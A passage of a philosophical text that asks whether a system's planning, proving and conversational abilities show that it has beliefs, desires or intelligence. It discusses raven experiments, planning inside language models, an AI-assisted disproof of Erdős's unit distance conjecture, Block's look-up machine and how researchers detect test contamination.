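| 4 | (1, 5), (2, 0) |

The state (1, 5) meets the goal. Tracing it back through (3, 3), (0, 3) and (3, 0) gives a plan: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one from it. The large jug has room for only two more litres, so one litre is left in the small jug.

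This is planning, since the program works out the steps before anyone takes them. It contains a small world model (a theorem links success at a wide range of goals to having one), and an interpreter might cautiously say that it believes the last move will leave one litre. It is harder to attribute a desire to the program, because it produces (2, 0) just as readily if someone changes the target to two litres.

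Like the jug program, a host planning a dinner works out the steps in advance. But she chose to give the dinner, she would be disappointed if nobody came, and she would call it off if her father fell ill. She and the program share only some information about what leads to what and a target that governs the search, so we can infer no more than that from the word "planning" alone.

Animals can't tell us what they have in mind, so experimenters have to infer it from their choices. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested five hand-raised ravens on two tasks that ravens have no natural tendency to perform. The birds learned to use a stone of the right size to get food out of an apparatus, and to trade a token to a human for food. The researchers then took the apparatus or the person away. An hour later, in a different place,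 they offered each bird a tray with the useful object and three useless ones. The apparatus or the person came back fifteen minutes after the bird chose.

The ravens took the stone and later used it in 79% of trials, and they picked the token 143 times out of 144. After a wait of seventeen hours, they chose and used the right object in 89% of the stone trials and 96% of the token trials. The researchers also added a less attractive piece of food to the tray. The birds passed up this food for the stone or the token about 73% of the time when the wait was fifteen minutes, and every time when there was no wait. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens consider how far off a reward is. They rejected habit as an explanation because every bird chose correctly on its first trial of each task, before it could have learned from the test.

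Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a much simpler mechanism produces similar results. His simulated ravens never imagine the future. They store only the value of perceiving a thing and the value of each action they might take when they perceive it. After every step, the value of the thing they perceived moves part of the way towards the value of what came next:

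new value = old value + *α* × (inborn value of what came next + learned value of what came next − old value)

Lind set the learning rate *α* at 0.2 and gave the best food an inborn value of 6. If all learned values start at zero, the first time a bird takes the stone, reaches the apparatus and gets the food, the apparatus rises in value to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The stone gains nothing, because the apparatus was worth nothing when the bird reached it. The second time, the stone leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so the stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After many repetitions the stone is worth almost as much as the food, and the bird takes it because the stone itself has become attractive.

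Lind put 500 simulated birds through the ravens' training and tests. The training alone made them favour the right object on the first trial, which undercuts the argument against habit. Like the real birds, they did worse when there was food on the tray and a wait, and chose almost perfectly when there was food but no wait. But they chose the stone less often than the real birds, perhaps because real ravens come to an experiment with years of experience. Lind claimed only that nobody can rule out the associative explanation.

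The earlier *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) found that chimpanzees and orangutans could keep an object and trade it for food later, but similarly allowed that the apes might have picked the object simply because it had so often brought them food. The review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* treats the dispute about ravens as open, but argues that some bird behaviour goes beyond association, since chicks with no relevant experience can find their way round a barrier by first moving away from what they want.

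If Lind is right about the ravens, they may still want food by Stalnaker's definition, since they are disposed to do things that get it. But they would have nothing that corresponds to a belief that the apparatus will be back in the morning. An experimenter could test this by letting a raven eat its fill of the reward food before it chooses. A bird that takes the stone to get the food should lose interest at once, whereas one drawn to the stone itself should keep taking it until experience lowers its value. Lind recommends tests of this general kind, in which the animal can't learn from new rewards during the test.

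With language models, researchers can look for the plan directly. A model writes one word fragment at a time, so it might compose a rhyming couplet by improvising until the end of the line and then looking for a word that fits. Researchers at Anthropic investigated this in 2025 with a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote any of this second line, its internal activity contained components that represented "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the components affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. The Anthropic researchers found such components in only about half of the poems they examined, though their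 tools may have missed some.

Intervening on a model is essential to showing that it plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 can be predicted, though counting takes no planning. They say that a model plans only if it has an inner representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. In one test, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" is coming. A Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters usually did this, and it did worse when they switched off the components for "accountant". In couplets, however, even the large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead.

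Other results seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues found signs of rhyme planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest with a billion parameters. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion, improvised on the same poem task. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues looked mainly for a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", while Hanna and Ameisen required a specific word or concept. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely compatible with a plan from a site in the network that drives the output, and finds that a model can show strong signs of such information without having such a site.

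When a model meets the strict test, it seems fair to attribute to it something like an intention to end the line with "rabbit", because it has a state that is about a future word and that selects the steps leading up to it. But that state affects only that line and isn't evidence that the model likes writing verse.

### Searching for a proof

A proof is a finite series of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A machine can therefore find any proof that exists by listing everything that follows from the axioms in one step, then in two, and so on until the theorem appears. This is impractical because the number of derivations grows so quickly with their length. With ten possible steps at each point, there are ten billion derivations of ten steps.

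An early program, the Logic Theorist, searched more selectively. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) compares the program's rules of thumb to the ones people use, and contrasts them with the systematic methods that computers ordinarily used. The program works backwards from the theorem. To prove "if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*", it looks for an axiom with a similar shape and finds "if *p* or *p*, then *p*". Replacing *p* with not-*p* gives "if not-*p* or not-*p*, then not-*p*". In this system "A implies B" is short for "not-A or B", so "not-*p* or not-*p*" can be rewritten as "*p* implies not-*p*", which completes the proof.

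The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Other programs soon proved all of them by more mechanical methods, so a program's success rate is weak evidence of how much its search resembles thinking.

In May 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open since 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a finer grid that gives slightly more, and conjectured that the number can never grow much faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced that the model had constructed sets of points with at least *n*<sup>1+*δ*</sup> such pairs, for a fixed *δ* greater than zero. Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds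 to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with increasingly complicated number systems, which allow many more unit distances. It was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had tried on a collection of Erdős's problems.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the model succeeded where people had failed, which bears on whether it was using the old listing method on better hardware. Thomas Bloom thinks that a mathematician would have had to try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with number systems that looked unpromising, and know a good deal of class field theory, a branch of number theory. He credits AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and wide technical knowledge.

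Timothy Gowers, writing in the same paper, suggests a way of measuring how hard a proof is to find, based on the shortest string of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the string is *k* bits long and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> strings. If the hints were ten bits long, a searcher could get through all 1,024 strings with patience or luck instead of insight, but a hundred bits would give too many strings to try. Gowers suspects that the hints for this disproof would be fairly short, starting with "look for a counterexample". He also expected that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions nobody could put down to luck and patience.

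*Seeking* a proof of a statement doesn't require believing it, since a mathematician may look for a proof in the morning and a counterexample in the afternoon. It requires at most an aim of settling the matter. *Accepting* a theorem means treating it as settled, for example by relying on it later. The Logic Theorist does this in a thin sense, because it can use one theorem in proving the next. A machine that prints each theorem and keeps no record of it doesn't accept it, and neither would a language model that proved a theorem in one conversation and called it an open question in the next.

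*Understanding* a proof requires still more, such as seeing which parts of it matter and what could replace them. When Sawin read the model's argument, he saw that one prime number could replace the several it had used, and Alon and colleagues call the original "unnecessarily subtle". This suggests that the model had missed something about its own proof, though people who discover proofs often miss such things too. The abridged record of its reasoning also contains a remark that the complexity of certain constructions might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Someone who understood the problem might well write that, whereas a machine listing derivations produces no such remarks. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model had not invented "something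 fundamentally new". But few human proofs contain anything fundamentally new, and the mathematicians who write them still understand them.

### Designing a game

Ludi, a program that the computer scientist Cameron Browne built for his doctorate in 2008, designs games by recombining existing ones. Combining rules at random would produce a good game only very occasionally. Ludi describes each game as a tree of rules for the board, the pieces, the moves and the ways of winning. To make a new game, it swaps branches between two existing games and makes a few random changes. If the result is playable, Ludi plays it against itself repeatedly and scores it on dozens of measures. Some detect basic faults, such as too many draws or a large advantage for whoever moves first. Others estimate how interesting the game is, such as drama, which is high if the eventual winner tends to come back from a bad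 position. Browne asked people to compare existing games and used their preferences to weight the measures.

Ludi produced 1,389 games, of which 19 passed its tests. One of them, Yavalath, later went on sale. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses. A player can therefore threaten to make four in a row where the opponent can block only by making three in a row and losing. Neither Browne nor the program wrote this tactic into the rules.

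GAVEL, which Graham Todd and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model in place of the random changes. The researchers trained the model on existing games written as code. The system removes part of a game, and the model fills the gap with rules that suit the rest. GAVEL then tests the result by simulated play and keeps the best game of each type, which stops it from producing only variations on a single idea. Some of its games belong to types not found in the original collection.

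Ludi ranked Yavalath above the games it discarded and acted on that ranking, so on a purely behavioural definition it preferred Yavalath. But a system can judge a game to be good without liking it, just as a judge at a wine competition can follow the official criteria and dislike the bottle that wins. Ludi's criteria came from Browne and his players, and if he had reversed the weights, it would have bred dull and lopsided games just as efficiently. Human designers apply standards too, but they also get bored by some games and want to play others again. Beliefs are easier to attribute to Ludi, because it has information about how often the first player wins a given game, and that information affects what it does next.

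### From "can" to "wants"

The jug program can plan how to get either one or two litres into the small jug. If being able to pursue a goal were enough to count as wanting it, the program would want both at once, and any general planner would want everything it could plan for. Similarly, a chess teacher who can play to win or to lose need not want either outcome until the game begins.

Acting on a request is different from merely being able to act on it. A taxi driver may have no wish to be at the airport, but on the way there he intends to get his passenger to the terminal. He also has a lasting aim of earning a living, which explains why he picks up passengers at all. A machine working on a request might likewise have a goal while the work lasts. OpenAI chose the problems that its model attempted in May 2026, and according to its announcement, people will choose the problems in future too.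 The model could still have been aiming at a proof once it had started.

Philosophers and psychologists have looked for signs that a system has a goal rather than merely tending towards some result. In 1890 William James contrasted Romeo with iron filings, which fly towards a magnet but just press against the card if one covers it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds another way to reach her, perhaps by climbing over it.

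Persistence is a poor sign by itself, since the filings also persist indefinitely, and people drop passing wishes at the first difficulty though these are still wishes. Finding new means is better evidence, because it suggests that the behaviour is organised around the outcome. In her ninth trial, one of the ravens found a way to open the apparatus without the stone. She seems to have been after the food and not just attached to the stone, though she may have discovered the method by fiddling with the apparatus. Lind's simulated birds could not have found a new method, because he gave them only a few possible actions.

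However, a simple search program can also find new means. Suppose someone blocks the tap over the small jug, so that the jug program can fill it only from the large one. The program can still get one litre into the small jug, by a completely different plan with ten moves:

(0, 5), (3, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 5), (3, 4), (0, 4), (3, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0)

A third proposal is that a system with goals of its own trades one against another. The ravens did something like this when they weighed a small reward now against a better one later. Lind's simulation reproduced the pattern, so the trade-off doesn't show that the birds were thinking about the delay. Many satellite navigation systems also trade a longer drive for avoiding a toll. A trade-off helps an interpreter work out how much weight the system gives each thing, but the driver can change those weights in the settings.

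The jug program and the navigation system have nothing that would count against such a change, but the host does. If someone asks her to ruin her own dinner, she will probably refuse, and if nobody mentions the dinner all day, she will still go shopping for it. This suggests the further condition that a goal is a system's own if it lasts from one request to the next and influences both which requests the system carries out and what it does unasked. The system need not have chosen the goal, since people don't choose to be hungry. It is hard to say whether any language model meets this condition, partly because the behaviour of language models shifts from prompt to prompt.

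The condition concerns what a system tends to do, so a list of what it *can* do won't show that the system meets the condition. The thesis about present abilities is therefore too strong for standing desires. It is more plausible for beliefs about what leads to what, and for the short-lived intentions of a system carrying out a plan. If the system's inner workings turn out not to matter, those beliefs and intentions may be enough to support the modest claim that a capable planner has *some* intentional states.

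### Whether a planning agent can be well off

The difference between a capacity and a goal also matters in ethics. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents such as the one that planned a Valentine's Day party may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. In outline, one version of their argument is:

1. On most leading theories of desire, these agents have desires.
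2. According to *desire satisfactionism*, a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what she wants.
3. So if desire satisfactionism and one of those theories are true, these agents can have wellbeing.

They base the first premise on how the agent works. Its language model scores the observations in its written memory for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day, which the agent can revise as things happen. The party began as a sentence in the same memory. That sentence has a meaning and affects what the agent does, roughly as common sense would expect a desire to. This is enough to satisfy Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism as well as the dispositional and interpretationist theories.

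To support the second premise, they cite the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet and no sensory pleasure. He gets that and dies happy, and his life seems to have gone well. They think the possibility that language agents have wellbeing is serious enough to make us reconsider how we treat the systems we build, though they don't claim to have proved it.

The main objection is that, although the agent is disposed to bring about a party, this disposition isn't the kind of desire that matters. Chris Heathwood distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear anything and gets nothing out of turning the radios on. It would be odd to say that each radio he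 turns on makes his life better.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that genuine attraction may depend on how the disposition arises. They suggest that an agent is attracted to an action if it reaches the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, but not if habit or a drug produces the action instead. The party planner would meet this condition for attraction.

But Quinn's man could also reason. He could buy batteries for a dead radio or work out how to get into a locked room with a radio in it, and the result would be no more attractive to him. If he lacks a real desire because his basic urge is abnormal, then whether a language agent has desires depends on whether its basic goal is normal, and it is unclear what would make a goal normal for a language agent. Someone typed in the sentence about the party. If the same person replaced it overnight with a sentence about preventing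 the party, the agent would probably spend the next day talking people out of coming. Desire satisfactionists would have to decide whether the agent was worse off, because its old desire was frustrated, or just as well off as before, because it had a new one. The ease of the switch is a reason to doubt that the agent ever cared about the party.

Other theories of wellbeing rely less on desire. According to *perfectionism*, a creature's life goes well to the extent that it develops and exercises the capacities that make it the kind of thing it is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft and stores each new skill in a library for later use. If perfectionism is right, abilities would contribute to wellbeing directly. Many people will object that nothing can go well or badly for a system without conscious experience. Even those who set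 consciousness aside have to explain why Voyager has a life that can go well when a well-maintained dishwasher does not. The natural answer is that Voyager is trying to achieve something, but its designers told it to "become the best Minecraft player in the world", so it is as unclear whether the goal is Voyager's own as it was with the party.

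## The machine that looks up every answer

The jug program finds its plan by searching through states one at a time. A machine could produce the same plans without any search by reading them off a printed list of the moves for every combination of target and blocked tap. Block imagined a machine of this kind that could converse on any subject, and argued that it would have no intelligence. If he is right, thought depends on a system's inner workings, and a range of abilities as wide as a person's isn't enough.

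### How the machine works

On the definition that Block was testing, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone types. His machine meets it as follows:

1. List every series of sentences that a typist could produce in an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys, and a typist can press only so many in an hour, so the list is finite, though enormous.
2. Keep only the series that read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible contribution. (If the opening sentence is a request to talk nonsense, nonsense counts as sensible.)
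3. Store what is left.
4. When the judge types sentence A, find the stored series that begin with A, pick one at random and type its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, find the series that begin with A, B and C, pick one and type its fourth sentence. Carry on until the hour is over.

Block supposed that a large and clever team would choose the sensible series and, to be convincing, would have to imitate one particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, as Shieber (2007) notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*.

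A second version of the machine stores a tree instead of a list. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. If the judge asks about gardening, the stored reply might be that Bertha grows only roses. Below that reply is one branch for a judge who asks why, another for a judge who asks for seven times eight, and one for every other string of letters. The tree takes up less room than the list because conversations that begin the same way share a branch.

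Ned Block (2010) argued in an online discussion that an unexpected question would not expose the machine, because the programmers write a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces the judge could type in the time left. Even a description of a laser, or of a device that breaks the laws of physics, would already have a reply. Questions about this morning's news are harder, since the programmers finished their work earlier. But a person can be intelligent without knowing the news, and the programmers could choose to imitate someone who has spent 25 years on a desert island.

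Block also extended the idea to a robot. Suppose that Martians have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If the dots are a fixed size, the number of different series the eyes could send in an hour is finite. Nobody would deny that the Martians think just because their eyes work this way. So a thinking creature could have a finite number of possible inputs, and programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each one in a robot. The robot would produce plans, proofs and new games as well as conversation.

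### The argument against capacity

Block's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly is sufficient for intelligence, then anything that could have this capacity would be intelligent.
2. There could be a look-up machine that has it.
3. The look-up machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.
5. An intelligent person could have the same capacity as the machine, and the relevant difference between them would lie in how they produce their replies.
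6. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the inner processing that produces it.

The last step in the argument is the doctrine Block calls *psychologism*. He admits the argument has a small gap, since a machine that always replies sensibly might still not reply exactly as any real person would. To close the gap, he imagines the programmers working out each of Aunt Bertha's replies from a complete theory of her psychology.

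Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there. In this respect it is like his two-way radio. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear each question before answering it, while the look-up machine can answer the judge even if all its programmers are dead. Block therefore grants the machine a capacity that the radio lacks, which is why the machine is a counterexample to the definition and the radio isn't.

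One might object that Block is giving "intelligent" a new meaning, because people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block replies with the case of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's answer against the first. His moves are brilliant, but anyone who learns his method stops crediting him with them. So the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with conversation by sending each of two judges whatever the other has just typed.

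Block argues that psychologism doesn't require a thinking system to process information as people do. He imagines Martians whose films we enjoy and whose scientists write for our journals. Psychologists then discover that Martians draw inferences by quite different means from ours. Block thinks it would be crude prejudice to conclude that they aren't intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing behaviour, but many others could still count as thinking. Block says that the look-up machine lacks the "richness" of processing that thought requires, and concedes that he can't say much about what this richness is. He thinks he doesn't need to, just as we wouldn't need a better definition of life to reject one that implied that paper clips were alive.

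The example is a bigger problem for some theories of belief than for others. On Lewis's account the machine has no beliefs, because nothing in it combines with anything else the way a belief combines with a desire. Dispositionalists who count cognitive dispositions can also deny that it has beliefs, since it never draws a conclusion. The example is a serious problem for anyone who relies on outward behaviour alone, and for interpretationists, because treating the machine as Aunt Bertha would predict its replies very well.

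Planning is less straightforward. The list that replaced the jug program produces plans without working out any steps, so it doesn't plan, and neither would Block's robot. A defender of the thesis about present abilities can therefore insist that no look-up machine has the ability to plan. This avoids the counterexample, but it makes inner processing part of the ability, so nobody could tell from the plans alone that a system had it.

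### Tables too large to exist

Suppose a judge asks 30 questions and chooses each from a list of only 1,000 sentences. The tree needs 1,000 replies to the first question. Any of 1,000 second questions may follow each reply, so the tree needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 10<sup>6</sup> replies at the second level, 10<sup>9</sup> at the third, and 1,000<sup>30</sup> = 10<sup>90</sup> at the thirtieth. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole reply, the machine would run out of atoms at the twenty-seventh question, and it would need the atoms of about ten billion universes to finish the conversation.

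A real conversation is far less restricted. Block quotes an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> strings for an hour's test. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, let the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words. He counted about 10<sup>367</sup> possible inputs each time. With around 50 turns, the tree would have more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> branching points.

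Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition he attacks is meant to explain what intelligence *is*, and an account of what something is has to hold in imaginary cases too. He also suggested that the machine might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, any region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

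Shieber accepts that the machine is possible in principle, and that passing a conversation test therefore doesn't *logically* guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a pass can rule out a look-up table in practice. One of the two parts of his argument uses a machine's performance on the questions a judge asks as evidence of how it would do on the questions she might have asked. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks *k* conversations at random, the probability that the machine does well in at least three quarters of them is less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000.

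The other part concerns storage. By recent estimates the universe can hold about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, and Shieber allows 10<sup>200</sup>. English carries roughly one bit per character, so there are about 2<sup>670</sup>, or a little over 10<sup>200</sup>, texts of 670 characters. A table with a reply to each of them wouldn't fit in the universe. But 670 characters is only about 140 words, which a person can speak in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1000</sup> times more than Shieber allows, the table could cover only conversations shorter than five minutes.

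The argument depends on the judge choosing her questions freely. A small table could cover the questions people usually ask, and a demonstrator who knows which ones it covers can steer the conversation towards them. Shieber points out that a transcript therefore proves little to anyone who wasn't there, because only the judge knows whether someone arranged the questions in advance. The argument also applies only to tables. Block suggested that a hybrid of a modest number of stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, since people get bored and misread things. McDermott answers that nobody has shown how such tricks could replace the full table.

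So Shieber saves the value of ability as evidence, because if a system converses freely for a few minutes, we can be practically certain that it isn't looking up every answer. To save the constitutive claim as well, one could say that a capacity for sensible replies is sufficient for intelligence if the system has it without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block reports that Dennett favours such an amendment. But this condition concerns the system's internal workings, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. It is also unclear whether the condition is strong enough. Block describes a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. He thought that this computer arguably doesn't think, even though it needs no enormous table, but he later told Shieber that this remark went too far.

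### Whether the behaviour is at fault

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the look-up machine isn't intelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside". If he is right, the constitutive claim would stand unchanged, because the machine can't do what intelligent speakers do and so isn't a case of ability without intelligence.

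The defence needs something that the machine can't do, and one candidate is telling the time. In *A note on the Chinese room*, an earlier paper about John Searle's thought experiment, Ben-Yami (1993) observed that a man who answers by rules alone couldn't respond correctly to "What is the time?", though any competent speaker must be able to. He argued that each way of giving the room this ability would also give it understanding. The typing version of Block's machine has the same limitation. But the robot version has senses, so its programmers could store a different reply for each position of the hands on a clock. That would make the table larger, but it is hard to see how it would make the machine understand anything.

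The machine might instead lack the ability to continue the conversation. When the hour is up, it has nothing left to say, whereas a person could go on. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. One could answer that human language mechanisms would go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired. Block accepts this, because it describes a difference in inner mechanisms. In any case, someone with an hour to live can still think during that hour, so the machine's silence after the test doesn't explain why it isn't thinking during the test. Without a better candidate for the missing ability, Ben-Yami's reply doesn't save the constitutive claim. It does give a reason to test systems on questions about their present surroundings, which a table prepared in advance is unlikely to cover.

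### Whether the table might think

McDermott challenges the assumption that the machine is mindless. He first asks who could have filled in the table. If an actor in another room answers the judge as Aunt Bertha, the judge is talking to the actor. Now suppose a vast troupe prepares a reply to each thing the judge might say next, and plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The troupe could stay two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually record the entire tree before the judge arrives. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people made by acting out the conversations.

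He then offers another way to make the table, which starts from a computer program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that such a program is possible and has beliefs. It repeats one cycle: read what the judge has typed, update a store of beliefs, reply. Programmers often speed up a repeating program by writing out some of its rounds in full, and for a conversation of limited length one could write out all of them. A much simpler program shows how this works. It reads a number, adds it to a running total and prints the total. If the only possible numbers are 1 and 2, and there are two rounds, we can replace the program with this table:

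| First number | First reply | Second number | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The table gives the same replies as the program, but it doesn't add or keep a total. McDermott proves that applying the same transformation to the model of Aunt Bertha yields Block's machine. Each step leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and he asks at which step it could have stopped having a mind. He also thinks people find the machine stupid because they compare the simple search routine with a person, when they should consider the whole table.

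But to fill in the replies, we had to work out 0 + 1, 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 2 + 2, just as the original program would have done. To fill in Aunt Bertha's table, one would likewise have to go through what the model does in every possible conversation. If the model thinks, the thinking would happen then, and the finished table would be a recording of it. McDermott treats a table made by actors as a recording of the actors' thoughts, and it is hard to see why a table made from a thinking program should be different. He describes the transformations as mindless, but they have to include the model's own steps.

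Small changes can also add up to a large one, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain, so the absence of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the table thinks. McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss the possibility out of hand. If he is right, the constitutive claim survives Block's attack, but its defenders have to take seriously the idea that a machine believes its husband is called Herb when all it does is find the next line in a list.

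### Who deserves the credit

A simpler reply is that the intelligence behind the machine's answers belongs to its makers. Block says this himself, but he denies that the same reasoning applies to every machine people design. He argues that a machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems would deserve credit for the results, just as children deserve credit for what they work out with brains they owe to their parents. The look-up machine is different because someone composed each of its answers in advance.

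A defender of the thesis could reply that the makers have the ability and the machine only transmits it, so the machine isn't a counterexample. But Block points out that a cosmic accident could produce an identical table with no makers, and the machine would be just as stupid. His objection is that the machine's processing is extremely simple, however the table was filled in. Requiring a system's abilities to have the right source also gives up the claim that its *present* abilities are enough, and raises the wider question of how a system's history bears on its mind. Still, such accidents are so unlikely that a long, sensible conversation is excellent evidence of intelligence somewhere, though perhaps not in the machine.

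### The Chinese Room

Searle's Chinese Room is often mentioned alongside Block's machine, but has a different target. Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in Chinese questions and receive replies as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concludes that nobody would come to understand Chinese just by following a program that simulated a Chinese speaker. His conclusion applies to any program, however much reasoning it carries out, whereas Block's argument leaves open that a program with rich enough processing could think.

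Block thinks that Searle's argument fails. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* quotes his point that even if Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, Bill's company may have. Likewise, the system may understand Chinese even if the man in Searle's Chinese room, who is only part of it, doesn't. This comparison exposes a gap in Searle's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything. If Searle were right, no ability that a computer had by running a program would be enough for understanding, however rich the processing inside it.

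### Memorised answers in language models

No language model could be a complete look-up table. Even a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each holding a whole reply, would run out of room after the fourth question of the toy conversation. But models memorise some of their training data, which may include the answers to a test. Researchers call this problem *contamination*. A model may answer contaminated questions roughly as Block's machine does, and answer other questions in another way.

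People mix the two methods as well. A pupil who has learned multiplication looks up 7 × 8 in memory and works out 4,212 × 5,301 on paper. The written method needs only the 100 products of single digits, whereas a table of all the products of two four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries. Finding that someone has memorised part of a subject therefore doesn't show that she can't reason about the rest.

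Researchers who have the training data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This search misses translations and paraphrases, and developers often keep their data private. Some test makers put a long random code in their files. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of those files. Researchers can also give a model the first half of a test question and see whether it continues with the exact wording of the second half.

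A further method uses the order of the questions. Suppose a published test lists its questions in an arbitrary order, and a model gives this order a higher probability than each of 99 random rearrangements. If the model had never seen the test, that would happen only about 1% of the time. The result is evidence that the model has seen the questions, but it doesn't show that the model relied on memory to answer them.

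New problems test this more directly. Researchers can change the numbers or names in an old question, write a fresh test of the same difficulty, or use problems published after the model's training data ended. If a model scores far better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, memory probably accounts for much of the difference. If it does equally well on both, stored answers can't explain its success, provided the new questions really are new. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture is an especially clear case, since nobody had found a disproof for the model to memorise.

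Success on new problems doesn't rule out every kind of memorisation. A model may store a general pattern for a type of problem and fill in the new numbers, as a pupil can use a formula she doesn't understand to find the area of a circle. It may also rely, as BERT did, on a shortcut that happens to work on the new problems. Harding and Sharadin's test can help expose both by checking whether the answer stays the same when an irrelevant number is added to the problem, and changes when the problem asks for the radius instead of the area. A model that still succeeds has something more general than a list of answers, but many inner processes could produce the same success.

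## Whether abilities reveal inner representations

Representationalists think the inner process that produces a system's success matters to whether the system has beliefs. If a woman believes that there is beer in the fridge, they say, her mind has stored a representation with that content, which causes her to go to the fridge and to be surprised if the shelf is empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this view. If it is right, a system's displays of ability, and even its complete set of dispositions, are only evidence of a belief.

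Schwitzgebel's *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (2019) attributes four theses to the strictest representationalists:

- *Presence:* normally, someone who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
- *Discreteness:* apart from marginal cases, the representation is either there or not there.
- *Kinematics:* rational actions come about because beliefs and desires act on each other in virtue of their specific contents.
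- *Specificity:* an action comes from particular beliefs and desires, and not from others that are close to them in meaning.

Eric Mandelbaum, one of his targets, replied in the comments that the description was fair. He had minor reservations, though one was that his theory might not need desires at all.

### Arguments from cognitive science

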